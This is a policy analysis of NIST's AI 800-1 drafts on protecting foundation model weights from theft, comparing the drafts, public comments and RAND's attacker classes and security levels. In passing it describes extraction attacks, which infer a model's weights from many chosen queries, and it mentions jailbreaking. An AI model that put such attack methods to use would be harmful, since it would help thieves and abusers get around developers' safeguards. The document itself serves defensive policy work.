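An appendix to the draft gives developers more leeway to continue than Objective 3 does. It says that if the available safeguards are not enough, including against theft, it "may be appropriate" to change the development plan significantly or not to build the model at all.

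### Security in proportion to risk

Practice 3.3 covers the defenses themselves. Its title calls for security "sufficient to prevent model theft", but it recommends that developers raise security in proportion to both the misuse risk the model poses and how important preventing theft is to managing that risk. Preventing theft may do little to manage the risk from a dangerous model if, for example, people can already download another model with the same abilities.

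AISI named some threats particular to foundation models. One is the copying of large amounts of data, since weights make up a very big file. Limiting how much data can leave the training network would be one defense, although the draft does not specify any. Another threat is the extraction attack, in which someone sends a model many carefully chosen requests and infers information about its weights from the answers. AISI's notes cite *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), in which the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered part of a commercial model this way. A limit on file transfers would not stop this attack because no file leaves the developer's servers, so the developer has to watch or restrict the requests instead.

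AISI recommended limiting access to weights within the organization to guard against insiders. For models that pose more severe risks, the appendix adds measures such as logging what employees do with the model, restricting it to the people who develop and evaluate it, and requiring several employees to be present when anyone uses it. AISI presented these as protection against employees who misuse a model, but logging use and having several employees present also make it harder to steal the model unnoticed.

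For everything else, the draft recommended that developers consider existing standards for sensitive data, including US government cybersecurity guidance. In its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, called for more detailed guidance on theft and proposed several changes to Objective 3.

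### The decision, step by step

The practices fit together in roughly the following order, though AISI did not set out the decision as a single procedure. Suppose a company is planning a closed model that it expects to be good at finding security holes in software.

1. The company writes its threat profiles. One describes a criminal gang that would use the model to break into hospital networks and demand ransoms. The company estimates how much the model would add to the gang's existing tools and how much harm would follow.
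2. It decides how much risk from the gang it is willing to accept, and draws up security goals with dates.
3. It forecasts the model's hacking ability from the test results of earlier models.
4. It asks whether its plan for preventing misuse depends on keeping the weights secret. It does, because the company intends to block hacking requests on its own servers. Had the answer been no, the rule on halting would not have applied.
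5. It estimates the chance that the gang, or someone who might supply the gang, could steal the weights despite the defenses that will be in place during training.
6. It combines that chance with the forecast and compares the result with the limit it set in step 2.

If the risk is within the limit, the company proceeds with training and repeats the assessment periodically. If the risk is above the limit, the company halts. It can then improve its security and return to step 5, as Practice 3.3 recommends when an earlier assessment has found an unacceptable risk. Or it can change the model, perhaps by removing material on hacking from the training data, and return to step 3. If neither brings the risk within the limit, the company does not train the model.

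### What the developer decides alone

The company in this example used its own judgment to choose the limit, estimate the chance of theft, and decide when its security was sufficient. Another company with the same model and the same defenses could accept more risk, go ahead, and still follow the draft.

The limit drew the most criticism, from groups with otherwise quite different aims. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, called an organization's own risk tolerance a "subjective" benchmark in its comments on the matching rule for deployment in Objective 5. It feared that people would come to expect developers to eliminate any possibility of harm. MIRI wanted independent experts and the public to at least be able to scrutinize the thresholds, and ideally wanted qualified third parties to set or approve them. It also asked for "red lines", firm commitments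 to halt development or limit deployment if specific tests show that a model has certain capabilities.

MIRI's proposal would make it harder for a developer to find a reason not to halt, which the draft makes fairly easy. Practice 2.1 lets a developer revise its thresholds as circumstances change, and AISI gives the example of an increase in the model's expected benefits. A developer whose planned model failed the test in Practice 3.2 could decide that the model was more valuable than it had thought, raise the threshold, and proceed.

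Developers can have honest reasons to revise a threshold, however. CDT and Data & Society (2024), two nonprofits that study technology's effects on society, argued that developers should not settle their risk tolerance "in a vacuum" before they know what a model can do, what benefits it might bring, and which safeguards work. They also warned that developers might overvalue the benefits when justifying their decisions. Under Practice 2.1, AISI suggested documenting only the thresholds, so outsiders would not see the reasoning behind them. CDT and Data & Society wanted developers to record how they had weighed risks, benefits and costs. Outsiders could then at least see when a company had raised a threshold and what reason it gave.

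More precise thresholds would help only if developers could tell when they had crossed them. RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024) called for more specific recommendations on threat profiles and risk thresholds. MIRI suggested numerical limits, such as no more than a 1-in-1,000 chance that deploying a model kills over 1,000 people, but acknowledged that there is no good way to check whether a developer has exceeded one. Chan and Anderljung preferred to rely more on capability thresholds, which tests can check more reliably. Under that approach, a developer goes ahead only if the model lacks a given dangerous capability or adequate safeguards are in place. Developers would not need to estimate the probability of a break-in to address theft, but someone would still have to decide how much security is adequate.

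For deployment, Practice 5.3 suggests that developers leave a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the risk they will tolerate, and a wider margin where the risk is more severe or less certain. Objective 3, which covers theft, does not ask developers to allow for error in their estimates, although the probability of theft is at least as hard to estimate as the risk from deployment, and a developer cannot undo a theft by withdrawing the model.

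The draft provides for some outside scrutiny. Practice 1.1 suggests consulting external experts on threat profiles. Practice 7.2 tells developers to regularly share information about their risk management with people independent of the project who can hold the developer to account, for instance by publicizing its failings. For theft, this information would include the risk assessments and summaries of the security measures and test results. However, the developer would choose the recipients and would have good reason to keep the group small, because a detailed account of how a red team reached the weights would also help a thief.

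## What did the second draft of January 2025 change, and why?

In the second draft of AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) kept its rule that developers should not build a model that depends on secrecy until they can protect the weights. But it removed most of the procedure for applying the rule, including the comparison with a risk limit the developer had set in advance. It also named specific security standards, added a control against dishonest insiders, and gave cloud companies a role in protecting weights. NIST explained some of the revisions when it announced the draft, but not the ones that matter most for theft.

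### The drafts side by side

Most of the advice on weights is in Objective 3, which went from three practices and 13 recommendations to two practices and nine recommendations in the second draft. The table also covers two passages outside Objective 3, one on risk limits and one on abandoning a model.

| Subject | First draft (July 2024) | Second draft (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Title of Objective 3 | "Manage the risks of model theft" | "Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary)" |
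| What to protect | Information and assets that would let an attacker recreate the model | The model itself, its weights, and other information that could help someone re-create it |
| Judging the thief | Assess each identified attacker's resources, motivations, tactics and sophistication | Consider possible attackers' motivations and sophistication |
| Judging the developer's own security | Compliance with cybersecurity best practices | The same, with NIST SP 800-53 and the SSDF as examples |
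| Before development | Combine expected capabilities with the chance of theft, and compare the result with the risk tolerance | Estimate the risk from unauthorized access, if such access could pose or significantly increase misuse risk |
| Models that depend on secrecy | Build only when the risk of theft is sufficiently mitigated (part of the objective) | Same rule, now the fifth recommendation under Practice 3.2 |
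| Halting | Adjust or halt until the risk is within the developer's thresholds | Adjust or halt on learning of an increased risk, until it is adequately managed |
| Repeating the assessment | Periodically, and before decisions that may significantly increase dangerous capabilities | As the developer puts security measures in place |
| Level of security | In proportion to misuse risk and to the importance of preventing theft | "Commensurate with risk", "to the extent possible" |
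| Insiders | For example, limit staff access to weights | For example, limit staff access or use two-party control |
| Risk limits (Practice 2.1) | Set a threshold for each threat profile | Match dangerous capabilities to mitigations |
| Last resort (Appendix B) | Do not develop the model at all | Delay developing it |

In the first draft, AISI had already asked for protection against theft only where necessary, so the words "if necessary" in the new title are not a retreat. AISI moved the condition from the text into the title, where readers are less likely to miss it. Scaling security to risk was not new in the second draft either.

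The new phrase "to the extent possible" qualifies only the level of security, though a developer with weak security could use it as an excuse. The rule on models that depend on secrecy has no such qualifier, so a developer that has done everything possible and still cannot protect the weights should not build such a model.

The second draft's objective matches the definition of model theft more closely. The first draft's glossary already defined the term broadly enough to include an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and uses the model where it is, but the objective mentioned only information and assets that would let someone recreate a model. The new objective mentions access to the model.

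AISI also loosened the assessment of attackers. Developers no longer have to judge the resources and tactics of each attacker on their list, and they need to consider penetration tests and cybersecurity red teams only "when relevant". The first draft tied the estimate to attackers the developer had already identified, most of whom would be people who want to use the model. That list could easily omit a skilled thief who only wants to sell the weights. The new phrase "possible threat actors" may cover such a thief better, although the practice still starts from the same threat profiles.

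### When to halt

In the first draft, the rule against building a model whose weights the developer cannot protect was part of Objective 3. The second draft demotes it to one of several recommendations, with almost the same wording. AISI describes an objective as a target outcome, but the second draft adds that recommendations "may not be appropriate in all cases".

The second draft made a larger change to the instruction to halt. Under the first draft, a developer was supposed to estimate the risk from theft before training a model, and wait to train it until that risk was within the developer's thresholds. Under the second, a developer should adjust or halt development when it "is made aware of an increased risk of unauthorized access".

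Suppose the company in the earlier example, which is training a closed model to find security holes in software, learns halfway through training that a criminal group has an engineer's password. This raises the risk of unauthorized access, so under the second draft the company should adjust or halt training until it has dealt with the problem. The second draft is clearer here than the first because it ties the instruction to an event. Under the first draft, the company might not have reconsidered until its next periodic review.

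Now suppose the company's security stays the same, but tests halfway through training show the model is far better at hacking than anyone forecast. A thief is no more likely to succeed but could do much more damage. Under the first draft, the company should revisit its estimate before any decision likely to increase such capabilities significantly, and halt if the risk exceeded the company's limit. The second draft's instruction to halt, read literally, does not apply because the risk of unauthorized access has not increased.

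The company could also reach the same decision by combining three of AISI's recommendations: test capabilities during training, reassess the safeguards that each capability needs, and match security to risk. A careful company would conclude from these that its security was no longer good enough for the model it was building. But it would have to make that connection itself, and none of the three includes an instruction to halt.

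The phrase "is made aware" also leaves open how hard the developer should look. AISI dropped the advice to revisit the estimate periodically. It now asks developers to reassess the risk of unauthorized access as they put security measures in place. That would help them learn whether the measures work, but not whether a new attacker has appeared since.

Appendix B, which lists example mitigations, also became milder. One row still has the heading "Stop developing a model if it presents significant misuse risk", but the strongest step in the text beside it is now to delay development. The U.S. AI Safety Institute removed the option of not developing the model at all. It also removed the option of canceling deployment, leaving only modifying or delaying it. A delay can last indefinitely, so the practical difference may be small. But "delay" suggests that the model will eventually be safe to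 build, and a developer may have no good reason to think so.

AISI relaxed its guidance on deployment more than its guidance on theft. In the first draft, it advised developers to widen access to a model "only when misuse risks are adequately managed". In the second, it advised them to base deployment decisions on the available safeguards and how well they work. It kept the word "only" in the theft rule for models that depend on secrecy.

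### Mitigations in place of thresholds

Practice 2.1 used to recommend that developers decide how much misuse risk was unacceptable and set a threshold for each threat profile. It now recommends that they work out which mitigations each dangerous capability requires.

For the hacking model, the old approach would have produced a limit on a risk such as ransomware attacks on hospitals. The new approach might produce a plan with conditions. If the model can find unknown flaws in widely used software without help, the company will restrict the weights to a handful of staff, require two people to approve any copy, and hire outsiders to try to steal the weights.

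Such a plan is easier to check, because a company can test whether a model finds software flaws but cannot directly measure the probability of a future attack on a hospital. Chan and Anderljung had preferred capability thresholds for much the same reason. AISI also added a recommendation that developers identify evidence that their planned mitigations are adequate, and a suggestion that they document the criteria they used to choose those mitigations. Under the first draft they would have documented only the thresholds. CDT and Data & Society had asked for more of the reasoning, and the new version partly provides it.

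The drawback is that the developer no longer has to commit to a limit in advance. The second draft still mentions risk tolerances as context for choosing mitigations and in the records that justify a decision to deploy a model. But it no longer includes a practice for setting them, and its glossary doesn't define the term. A developer under commercial pressure could argue that the security it already has is adequate. It can also revise its plans because it expects greater benefits from the model, which was a weakness of the thresholds too.

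In Practice 2.2, which covers security planning, AISI removed the specific recommendation to define security goals and a timeline for meeting them, although the overall plan should still include timelines. It also added physical security, which Chan, Anderljung and three colleagues had asked for. This addition is useful for protecting weights because a visitor with a portable drive can copy them even if the network is otherwise well protected.

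### Who sees the records

Under the second draft, a developer's records on theft would consist of evidence from its security tests and a summary of its defenses, perhaps with references to the standards it followed. AISI had earlier also listed the theft assessments, including those made before major decisions. A developer would still document a risk assessment for each threat profile, but this might not show an outsider whether the developer had considered theft before it began training.

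The second draft also changes who developers should share information with. The first draft recommended people who were independent of the project and could hold the developer to account. Practice 7.2 now recommends other developers and companies in the supply chain, to advance the science of AI safety. These readers may understand the security measures better than a watchdog group would, but some will be customers or business partners with little wish to embarrass the developer. AISI suggests that developers might share sensitive details only with national security authorities.

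AISI now recommends that transparency reports include roadmaps for safety and security improvements. For instance, a company could publish the date by which it intends to have two-party control over its weights, without revealing how the system works. The public could then see whether the company met that date.

### What AISI added

AISI still recommends that developers consider how well they comply with cybersecurity best practices when they judge the chance of a break-in, but it now gives two examples. They are NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of security and privacy controls for information systems and organizations, and the SSDF, whose endnote cites SP 800-218A, the profile for AI. A developer can therefore use its work under SP 800-218A, such as separate storage for weights and least privilege, as evidence when it assesses the risk of theft under AI 800-1. AISI cites the same endnote when it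 recommends that developers consider adopting government security guidance, so they can use the two publications both to judge existing defenses and to choose new ones.

The endnote links to the April 2024 draft of SP 800-218A, although NIST had finished the document six months before AISI released the second draft. A developer who relied on the April text would miss the final version's added recommendation to allow only indirect access to weights.

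The second draft adds two-party control, which SP 800-218A calls multi-party authorization, to Objective 3 to protect weights from insiders. Appendix B of the first draft already had a related idea, where AISI suggested requiring several employees to access the most dangerous models together. In Objective 3, AISI offers two-party control as an alternative to limiting staff access, so a developer could follow the recommendation with either measure.

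Appendix B also became stricter about the people who build a model. The first draft suggested limiting access to a dangerous model to those directly involved in developing and evaluating it, while the second suggests restricting and monitoring even their access if the risk is severe enough. This is a sensible precaution against theft, because the people who work on a model every day have the best opportunity to copy it.

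The second draft added a section on the AI supply chain, with advice for companies other than the original developer. Cloud providers and others that supply computing power can protect weights with physical and cybersecurity measures, and can work with developers to keep those measures proportionate to the misuse risk. AISI refers them to Objective 3. The first draft had mentioned cloud providers mainly as partners who might help deploy a model. The new advice matters most to laboratories that train on rented machines. AISI left the developer and the provider to divide the work, and did not address what should happen if the developer wants more protection than the provider will supply.

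AISI also stated that the whole document applies to marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond attackers' existing tools. Developers were already supposed to make this comparison for each threat profile, but now it defines the document's scope. Suppose a company guards a closed model that can explain how to make a certain toxin, and a competitor publishes the weights of a model that explains it equally well. The first company would have little reason under AI 800-1 to keep guarding its weights because of that toxin, even if they had cost a lot to train.

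A model can therefore need less protection over time as public models improve. AISI tells developers to update their estimates when outside changes make harm more or less likely. Comparing models with public ones concentrates protection on companies whose models can do dangerous things that no public model can, which seems right. But developers have to make the comparison for every harmful task. If a closed model were no better than public ones at chemistry but far better at hacking, its developer would still need to protect the weights.

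Finally, AISI added two appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse, both discussing the attackers a developer should expect. With these and a third new appendix, on testing, the document grew from 19 pages before the endnotes to 58. The two misuse appendices do not always fit the main text. AISI warns that some cross-references may not match, and the chemical and biological appendix still calls Appendix B by its title from the first draft. AISI probably wrote parts of the misuse appendices before it had finished revising the rest.

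### What counts as "unauthorized access"

AISI replaced the term "model theft" but kept nearly the same glossary definition. It still covers both taking information that would help someone recreate a model and getting past security measures to use the model. The new term fits this definition better, because someone who breaks in and uses a model without copying it has not stolen it in the ordinary sense.

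A footnote to Objective 3 adds a distinction between unauthorized access and unauthorized use. Unauthorized access generally means breaching a system or asset that the intruder "has not been granted any access to". Unauthorized use means misusing access that the developer granted, for example by jailbreaking a model or violating its terms of service.

Objective 3 therefore does not cover a customer who jailbreaks a public chatbot. The glossary is consistent with this, because it refers to measures that prevent access to the model itself, and a jailbreaker already has access. Under both the footnote and the glossary, an outsider who uses a stolen password to reach an unreleased model gains unauthorized access.

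The footnote and the glossary seem to conflict over people who have some access and use it to take more. For example, a paying customer might mount an extraction attack, inferring information about a model's weights from its answers. Under the footnote, this looks like unauthorized use, because the customer's access is legitimate. Under the glossary, it looks like unauthorized access, because the customer obtains information about the model without permission. Practice 3.2 supports the glossary's reading, since it lists extraction attacks among the vulnerabilities that a developer's security should address.

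An engineer who copies the weights onto a personal drive poses the same problem. The company gave the engineer access to the files, so under a strict reading of the footnote, no unauthorized access occurred. But AISI tells developers to consider insiders in Practice 3.1 and to protect against them in Practice 3.2, so it can't have meant to exclude the engineer.

The glossary is the better guide, because the footnote gives only the general meaning and refers readers to the glossary for the full definition. A company that sorted incidents by the footnote might send extraction attempts to the team that deals with abusive customers, and the people responsible for protecting the weights might not hear about them.

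### What NIST explained and what it left out

NIST listed five main updates when it announced the second draft: the new appendix on testing, the two appendices on particular kinds of misuse, more emphasis on marginal risk, changes to make the guidelines useful to developers of open models, and more material for the rest of the supply chain. It attributed improvements in general to feedback. In the announcement, NIST did not explain the changes to the halting rule, the thresholds or the term "model theft".

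NIST itself explained the new scope and, in general terms, the new role for cloud companies. AISI made the other changes to the advice on weights after commenters asked for similar ones. This suggests that the comments prompted those changes, but AISI's staff may have had their own reasons.

The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, has said that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. In its comment, the Alliance asked for a marginal-risk standard, attention to the whole supply chain and guidance that open developers could follow, and all three appear in NIST's list. Other organizations asked for the same things, so the Alliance's comment was probably only part of the reason NIST included them.

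The marginal-risk language fairly clearly comes from a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, which recommended weighing the marginal risks and benefits of models with public weights. SIIA, a software trade association, quoted NTIA's reason in its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), which was to avoid stricter limits on open models than on other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. TechFreedom (2024), a think tank, quoted NTIA's conclusion that there was not enough evidence to say either that restrictions on open models were warranted or that they never would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also cited the report. AISI now cites it in an endnote to the sentence on marginal risk, so the two agencies' positions are closer than in the summer of 2024.

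The request for more on the supply chain came mainly from organizations concerned about what happens to a model after release. Mozilla (2024) pointed out that anyone can copy and modify an open model, often without the original developer's knowledge, and said that one set of obligations could not fit everybody involved. The AI Alliance did not want developers to have to "micromanage" other companies' uses of their models. These concerns explain why AISI wrote about hosting platforms and companies that adapt models better than they explain why it asked cloud providers to guard weights. AISI may have decided to include cloud providers on its own, since its first draft had already cited research on their role in AI regulation.

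### The argument over open models

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argued in *Comment on NIST/AISI AI 800-1* (2024) that Objective 3 assumed weights were a closely guarded secret. Open models have published weights, so the objective seemed to treat every open release as a failure.

The text did not quite support this reading, since AISI had applied the objective only where necessary and had applied the rule on building only to models that depend on secrecy. But the objective's title contained no such limit, so someone who read only the list of seven objectives could reasonably have agreed with Ball. The second draft added the words "if necessary" to that list. No source shows that AISI did so because of his comment, but the change closely matches his concern.

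Ball also judged nine of the 14 example safeguards in Appendix B "fully incompatible" with open models. A tenth seemed to him to advise against releasing weights at all. His count is slightly harsh, because one of the nine was to limit staff access to weights, which a developer can do until it publishes them. But his general point was fair, because a developer cannot control copies that other people run.

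The list in the second draft has 20 items, and several of the new ones suit developers who publish their weights. For example, these developers can set up a way to learn about misuse of those weights or help improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders. AISI replaced the item about choosing the right level of access to weights with one about releasing a model in stages. It kept the warning that developers have few options once weights are widely available.

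Mozilla's requests were among those that the second draft matched most closely. Mozilla asked AISI to include open-source repositories in the definition of a distribution channel, and AISI did. It also asked for advice that small organizations could scale to their means, and AISI added that implementation may vary with a developer's size and resources. Mozilla acknowledged that scaling the advice this way could introduce additional risk. This could be true for weights in particular, because a stolen model is equally dangerous whatever the size of the company that trained it. A small developer can reasonably have simpler procedures, but if its model is very dangerous, it needs strong protection for the weights or a partner who can provide it.

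Other requests had less effect. TechFreedom wanted NIST at least to specify which practices apply to open models and which to closed ones. AISI did not label the practices that way, and Objective 3 still has no sentence about open models. Mozilla and SIIA described access as a gradient from a chat window to a full download, and Mozilla wanted AISI to describe the risks at each step. AISI still told testers to consider different levels of access but did not organize the guidance around them.

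### Possible reasons for the softer wording

The commenters' worries about open models do not explain why AISI removed the thresholds or loosened the instruction to halt. Those passages applied to closed models, whose developers rely on secrecy.

Concern about feasibility is one likely reason for the changes. SIIA asked AISI to match its recommendations to what was technically possible, and to call a practice "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. The AI Alliance objected that AISI expected developers to use methods that nobody had developed yet. AISI then acknowledged in a new footnote that some objectives may be difficult to achieve fully given the current state of the science, and added "to the extent possible" to the practice on security.

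SIIA's argument, however, was about measuring misuse and did not discuss Objective 3. It is much less persuasive for protecting weights, because encryption and access controls are familiar tools with published standards, while there is no settled method for measuring how much a model helps someone who wants to poison people. If AISI added the qualifier in response to comments like SIIA's, it applied a concession about measurement to a part of the guidance where it was less necessary.

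SIIA also warned that legislators and regulators might turn NIST's voluntary advice into legal requirements, and cited Colorado's AI law as an example of one that draws on NIST guidance. A company can ignore a voluntary recommendation to halt development, but might not be able to if a statute adopted it. That would give AISI a reason to be cautious about recommending a halt, although NIST has not said that it was.

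SIIA's comments also fit the changes to disclosure. SIIA argued that publishing details of misuse risks could help attackers, and that companies might hold back for fear of legal liability. AISI's decision to direct detailed information to other companies, and sensitive details to the government, would ease both concerns. The concern about attackers is serious for weights. Fear of liability is a weaker reason to withhold details from independent reviewers, because a developer could share them in confidence.

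The comments on thresholds conflicted. ICLE, a law and economics research center, objected to what it called an overly restrictive model of risk assessment, and SIIA considered a developer's own risk tolerance subjective. RAND, Chan and Anderljung wanted more precision, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted outside scrutiny. AISI removed the thresholds instead of defining them better or opening them to review. Perhaps it concluded that nobody yet knew how to set them well, but this is a guess.

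The organizations that wanted stricter guidance got less of what they asked for. MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) welcomed the first draft and said later guidance was needed on accidents and on misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. The second draft still excludes accidental harm. IAPS, the think tank that had proposed several changes to Objective 3, wanted more detailed guidance on theft. AISI added named standards and two-party control, but no instructions for choosing among the many controls in those standards or for testing whether they would stop a thief.

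## Is protection scaled to the risk of the model or to the capability of the attacker?

NIST scales protection mostly to the risk of the model. Both NIST documents recommend stronger protection for weights whose theft would do more harm, and neither specifies a kind of attacker that a dangerous model's defenses must withstand. AISI came closest to specifying one in two appendices to the second draft of AI 800-1. The main alternative is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which sorts attackers into five classes and defines five levels of security by the class each should stop.

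### RAND's attackers and security levels

In the RAND report, Sella Nevo and five colleagues number the classes of attacker OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity") and the security levels SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, should stop attackers in OC3 and below.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Who might carry them out |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
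| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals (OC2) | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups that are making only a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Attacks by crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorist organizations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading hacking institutions (OC4) | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
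| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | The most capable states, in a handful of cases |

The classes describe operations rather than organizations, so the same intelligence service might mount an OC4 attack on one company and an OC5 attack on another, depending on how badly it wants what each company has. RAND estimates that the leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while even the most advanced states rarely mount an OC5 operation.

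Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. RAND got this order by combining funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and existing access into a single scale, which fits some attackers poorly. OC3 includes both foreign crime syndicates and a company's own employees, though the two groups would steal weights in quite different ways. RAND put them in one class because defending against either takes a similar investment, and its SL3 includes the measures for both. A developer that stops at SL2 has no planned defense against insiders, which RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level.

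To match defenses to attackers, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting known software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. It scored each method from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, based on how likely a single operation was to succeed against an ordinary technology company. RAND generally assigned a defense against a method to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. Eight methods were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A developer could reasonably leave those eight aside only if it was worried about criminals but not states.

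RAND makes weaker claims for the higher security levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop all or most of the attacks its level covers. At SL5, RAND requires only a plausible claim that the system would stop most of them. In 2024, RAND judged that no developer could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The levels also assume that any state attacker is foreign and steals in secret. A developer would find it much harder to protect its weights from its own government if that government used its power against companies at home.

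The levels also don't tell a developer how much security a particular model needs. RAND left out models whose weights are not critical to protect, and suggested that developers might eventually choose measures according to each model's assessed risk. Risk therefore matters in RAND's scheme too, but in choosing the level. Once a developer has chosen a level, the attacker's capability determines how much security is enough.

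RAND revised the report in June 2024 only to add acknowledgments, correct the formatting and expand an appendix. A follow-up RAND report applies the same five classes to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, which are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. RAND did not intend the original levels as a standard, but Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since set out to write one for the top level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

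### Where the NIST documents stand

SP 800-218A scales protection to risk. It calls for "risk-proportionate" controls on weights and recommends that developers check the security of their automated development tools as often as the risk warrants. Booth and colleagues also expect a developer's approach to change as a model gains new capabilities. They do not sort attackers into classes. For threat modeling, they refer readers to a NIST taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that covers attackers' goals and capabilities, but each developer has to decide which attackers to plan for.

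They also describe the risk-based approach as dealing with threats "from the organization's perspective". A company that makes a harmless but valuable model can therefore count the money it would lose if a foreign competitor got the weights, which AI 800-1 does not cover. But a company looking at risk from its own perspective may give little weight to the harm a thief would do to other people.

AISI also scaled security to risk in both drafts of AI 800-1, with the attacker's sophistication as one input to the risk estimate. The second draft cites the RAND report where it mentions sophistication and again where it recommends defenses suited to foundation models, but AISI did not adopt RAND's classes.

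If a developer concludes that an intelligence service could probably steal its weights, AI 800-1 treats this as one input that raises the estimated risk. The developer may still accept the total risk because the service could do little harm with the model. If the developer had committed to SL4, however, the same conclusion would mean that its security did not meet the requirement.

### The two appendices

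Appendix D of the second draft covers chemical and biological misuse. In section D.3.1, AISI suggests that developers can manage many of these risks by verifying customers' identities and restricting what they can do through an API, since this keeps out unsophisticated actors. It says developers "may not need the highest levels of information security" for their weights unless their threat assessment finds risks from sophisticated, well-resourced actors.

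This makes the attacker's capability the deciding factor for the most expensive protection. But the passage mainly describes when developers can do less. For a developer that faces such an attacker, AISI suggests only in general terms, later in the same section, considering "robust" information security for capabilities that warrant it. An endnote there refers to a short summary of RAND's report.

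The passage also depends on whom the developer includes in its threat assessment. Appendix D distinguishes states from other actors and gives three examples of non-state actors: an organized violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. AISI suggests assessing several abilities for each kind of actor, including laboratory experience, access to materials and the potential to steal model weights. Listing theft as a separate ability is useful because a trained virologist could be very good at using a stolen model without knowing how to steal one. But all the actors in these examples want to use the model themselves, so the list omits a thief who would pass the weights to someone else.

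Appendix E covers cyber misuse, where the thief and the user are more likely to be the same person because, as AISI points out, people who want a model for hacking may be willing and able to hack the developer to get it. In section E.3.2, AISI recommends that developers consider whether their security can keep out the attackers they have identified, "potentially up to and including nation-state threat actors". The recommendation applies wherever a break-in would undermine an assumption behind the developer's plan for preventing misuse, such as that everyone reaches the model through an API. Most closed models with dangerous hacking skills would meet that condition.

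This is the closest either NIST document comes to RAND's approach. The developer has to consider whether its defenses would work against a particular adversary, which is more demanding than considering whether they are proportionate. But the developer decides which adversaries to identify, so a company that listed only ransomware gangs could conclude that its security was sufficient without considering an intelligence service.

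To help with the list, AISI suggests grouping attackers by motive and sophistication, such as by separating those who use zero-days (software flaws still unknown to the maker) from those who rely on ready-made tools. It also mentions groups that sell zero-days or access to networks they have broken into. According to Appendix D, government agencies can tell developers more about likely attackers. A company would need that kind of help to judge a foreign state's intentions. Neither appendix has a fixed rule that a model with a certain capability must withstand a certain class of attacker.

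### Putting both scales in one formula

The attacker's capability is part of any sensible estimate of risk, so the two scales are closely related. For theft, one can write misuse risk as:

**Risk = the sum, over all attackers, of P(attempt) × P(success) × marginal harm**

P(attempt) is the chance that an attacker tries to steal the weights in a given period. P(success) is the chance that the attempt gets past the developer's defenses. Marginal harm is the harm that this attacker would do with the model beyond what it could do anyway. Neither NIST document contains the formula, but it fits AISI's definition. RAND's classes and levels mainly concern P(success). The model's capabilities determine much of the marginal harm, and they also affect P(attempt), since a more useful model attracts more thieves.

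Marginal harm depends on the attacker as well as the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a model might help a weapons developer design an experiment or understand uranium enrichment, but it does not supply the virus or the centrifuges. The same model can therefore create very different levels of risk in the hands of a novice, a trained expert and a state program that already has some of these resources. AISI likewise notes in Appendix D that a model adds less risk where an actor was already likely to succeed without it.

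An invented example shows how the terms interact. Two developers each have a closed model, one good at biology and the other at hacking. For each model, there is a 50% chance that a criminal group tries to steal it and a 50% chance that a state does. The developers have the same defenses, which the criminals would get past 2% of the time and the state 60% of the time.

The biology model would add 100 units of marginal harm in the criminals' hands, because they could not make a pathogen without it. It would add only 5 units for the state, which has its own weapons scientists. The hacking model would add 20 units for the criminals and 100 for the state, which has the staff and the targets to use it on a large scale. The last two rows of the table show what happens if better security cuts the state's chance of success to 10%.

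| Model and security | Risk from criminals | Risk from the state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, current security | 0.5 × 0.02 × 100 = 1 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 5 = 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Hacking, current security | 0.5 × 0.02 × 20 = 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30 | 30.2 |
| Biology, better security | 0.5 × 0.02 × 100 = 1 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Hacking, better security | 0.5 × 0.02 × 20 = 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5 | 5.2 |

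The same improvement removes 1.25 units of risk from the biology model and 25 from the hacking model. Someone who looked only at the attackers would protect the two models equally, because the same state might attack both. Someone who looked at the risk would improve the hacking model's security first. (The example keeps the criminals' chance of success fixed for simplicity. In practice, defenses that hinder a state would usually hinder criminals too.)

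Because the formula adds up all attackers, many weak attackers can matter more than one strong one. RAND's scores describe a single operation, but RAND also notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If ten criminal groups each made one independent attempt with a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one stole the weights would be about 18%.

A developer can also use the formula in reverse, to turn a limit on risk into a requirement to withstand a particular attacker. Suppose both developers decide to accept no more than 2 units of risk, and the criminals' figures stay the same. The biology developer then has to keep the state's chance of success to 40% or less, and the hacking developer to 3.6% or less. RAND's levels express this kind of requirement in words. NIST left it to each developer to derive the requirement from its limit on risk.

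### If the thief passes the weights on

The low figure for the biology model depends on the state keeping its copy to itself. If the copy reaches the criminals, they can do 100 units of harm without stealing anything.

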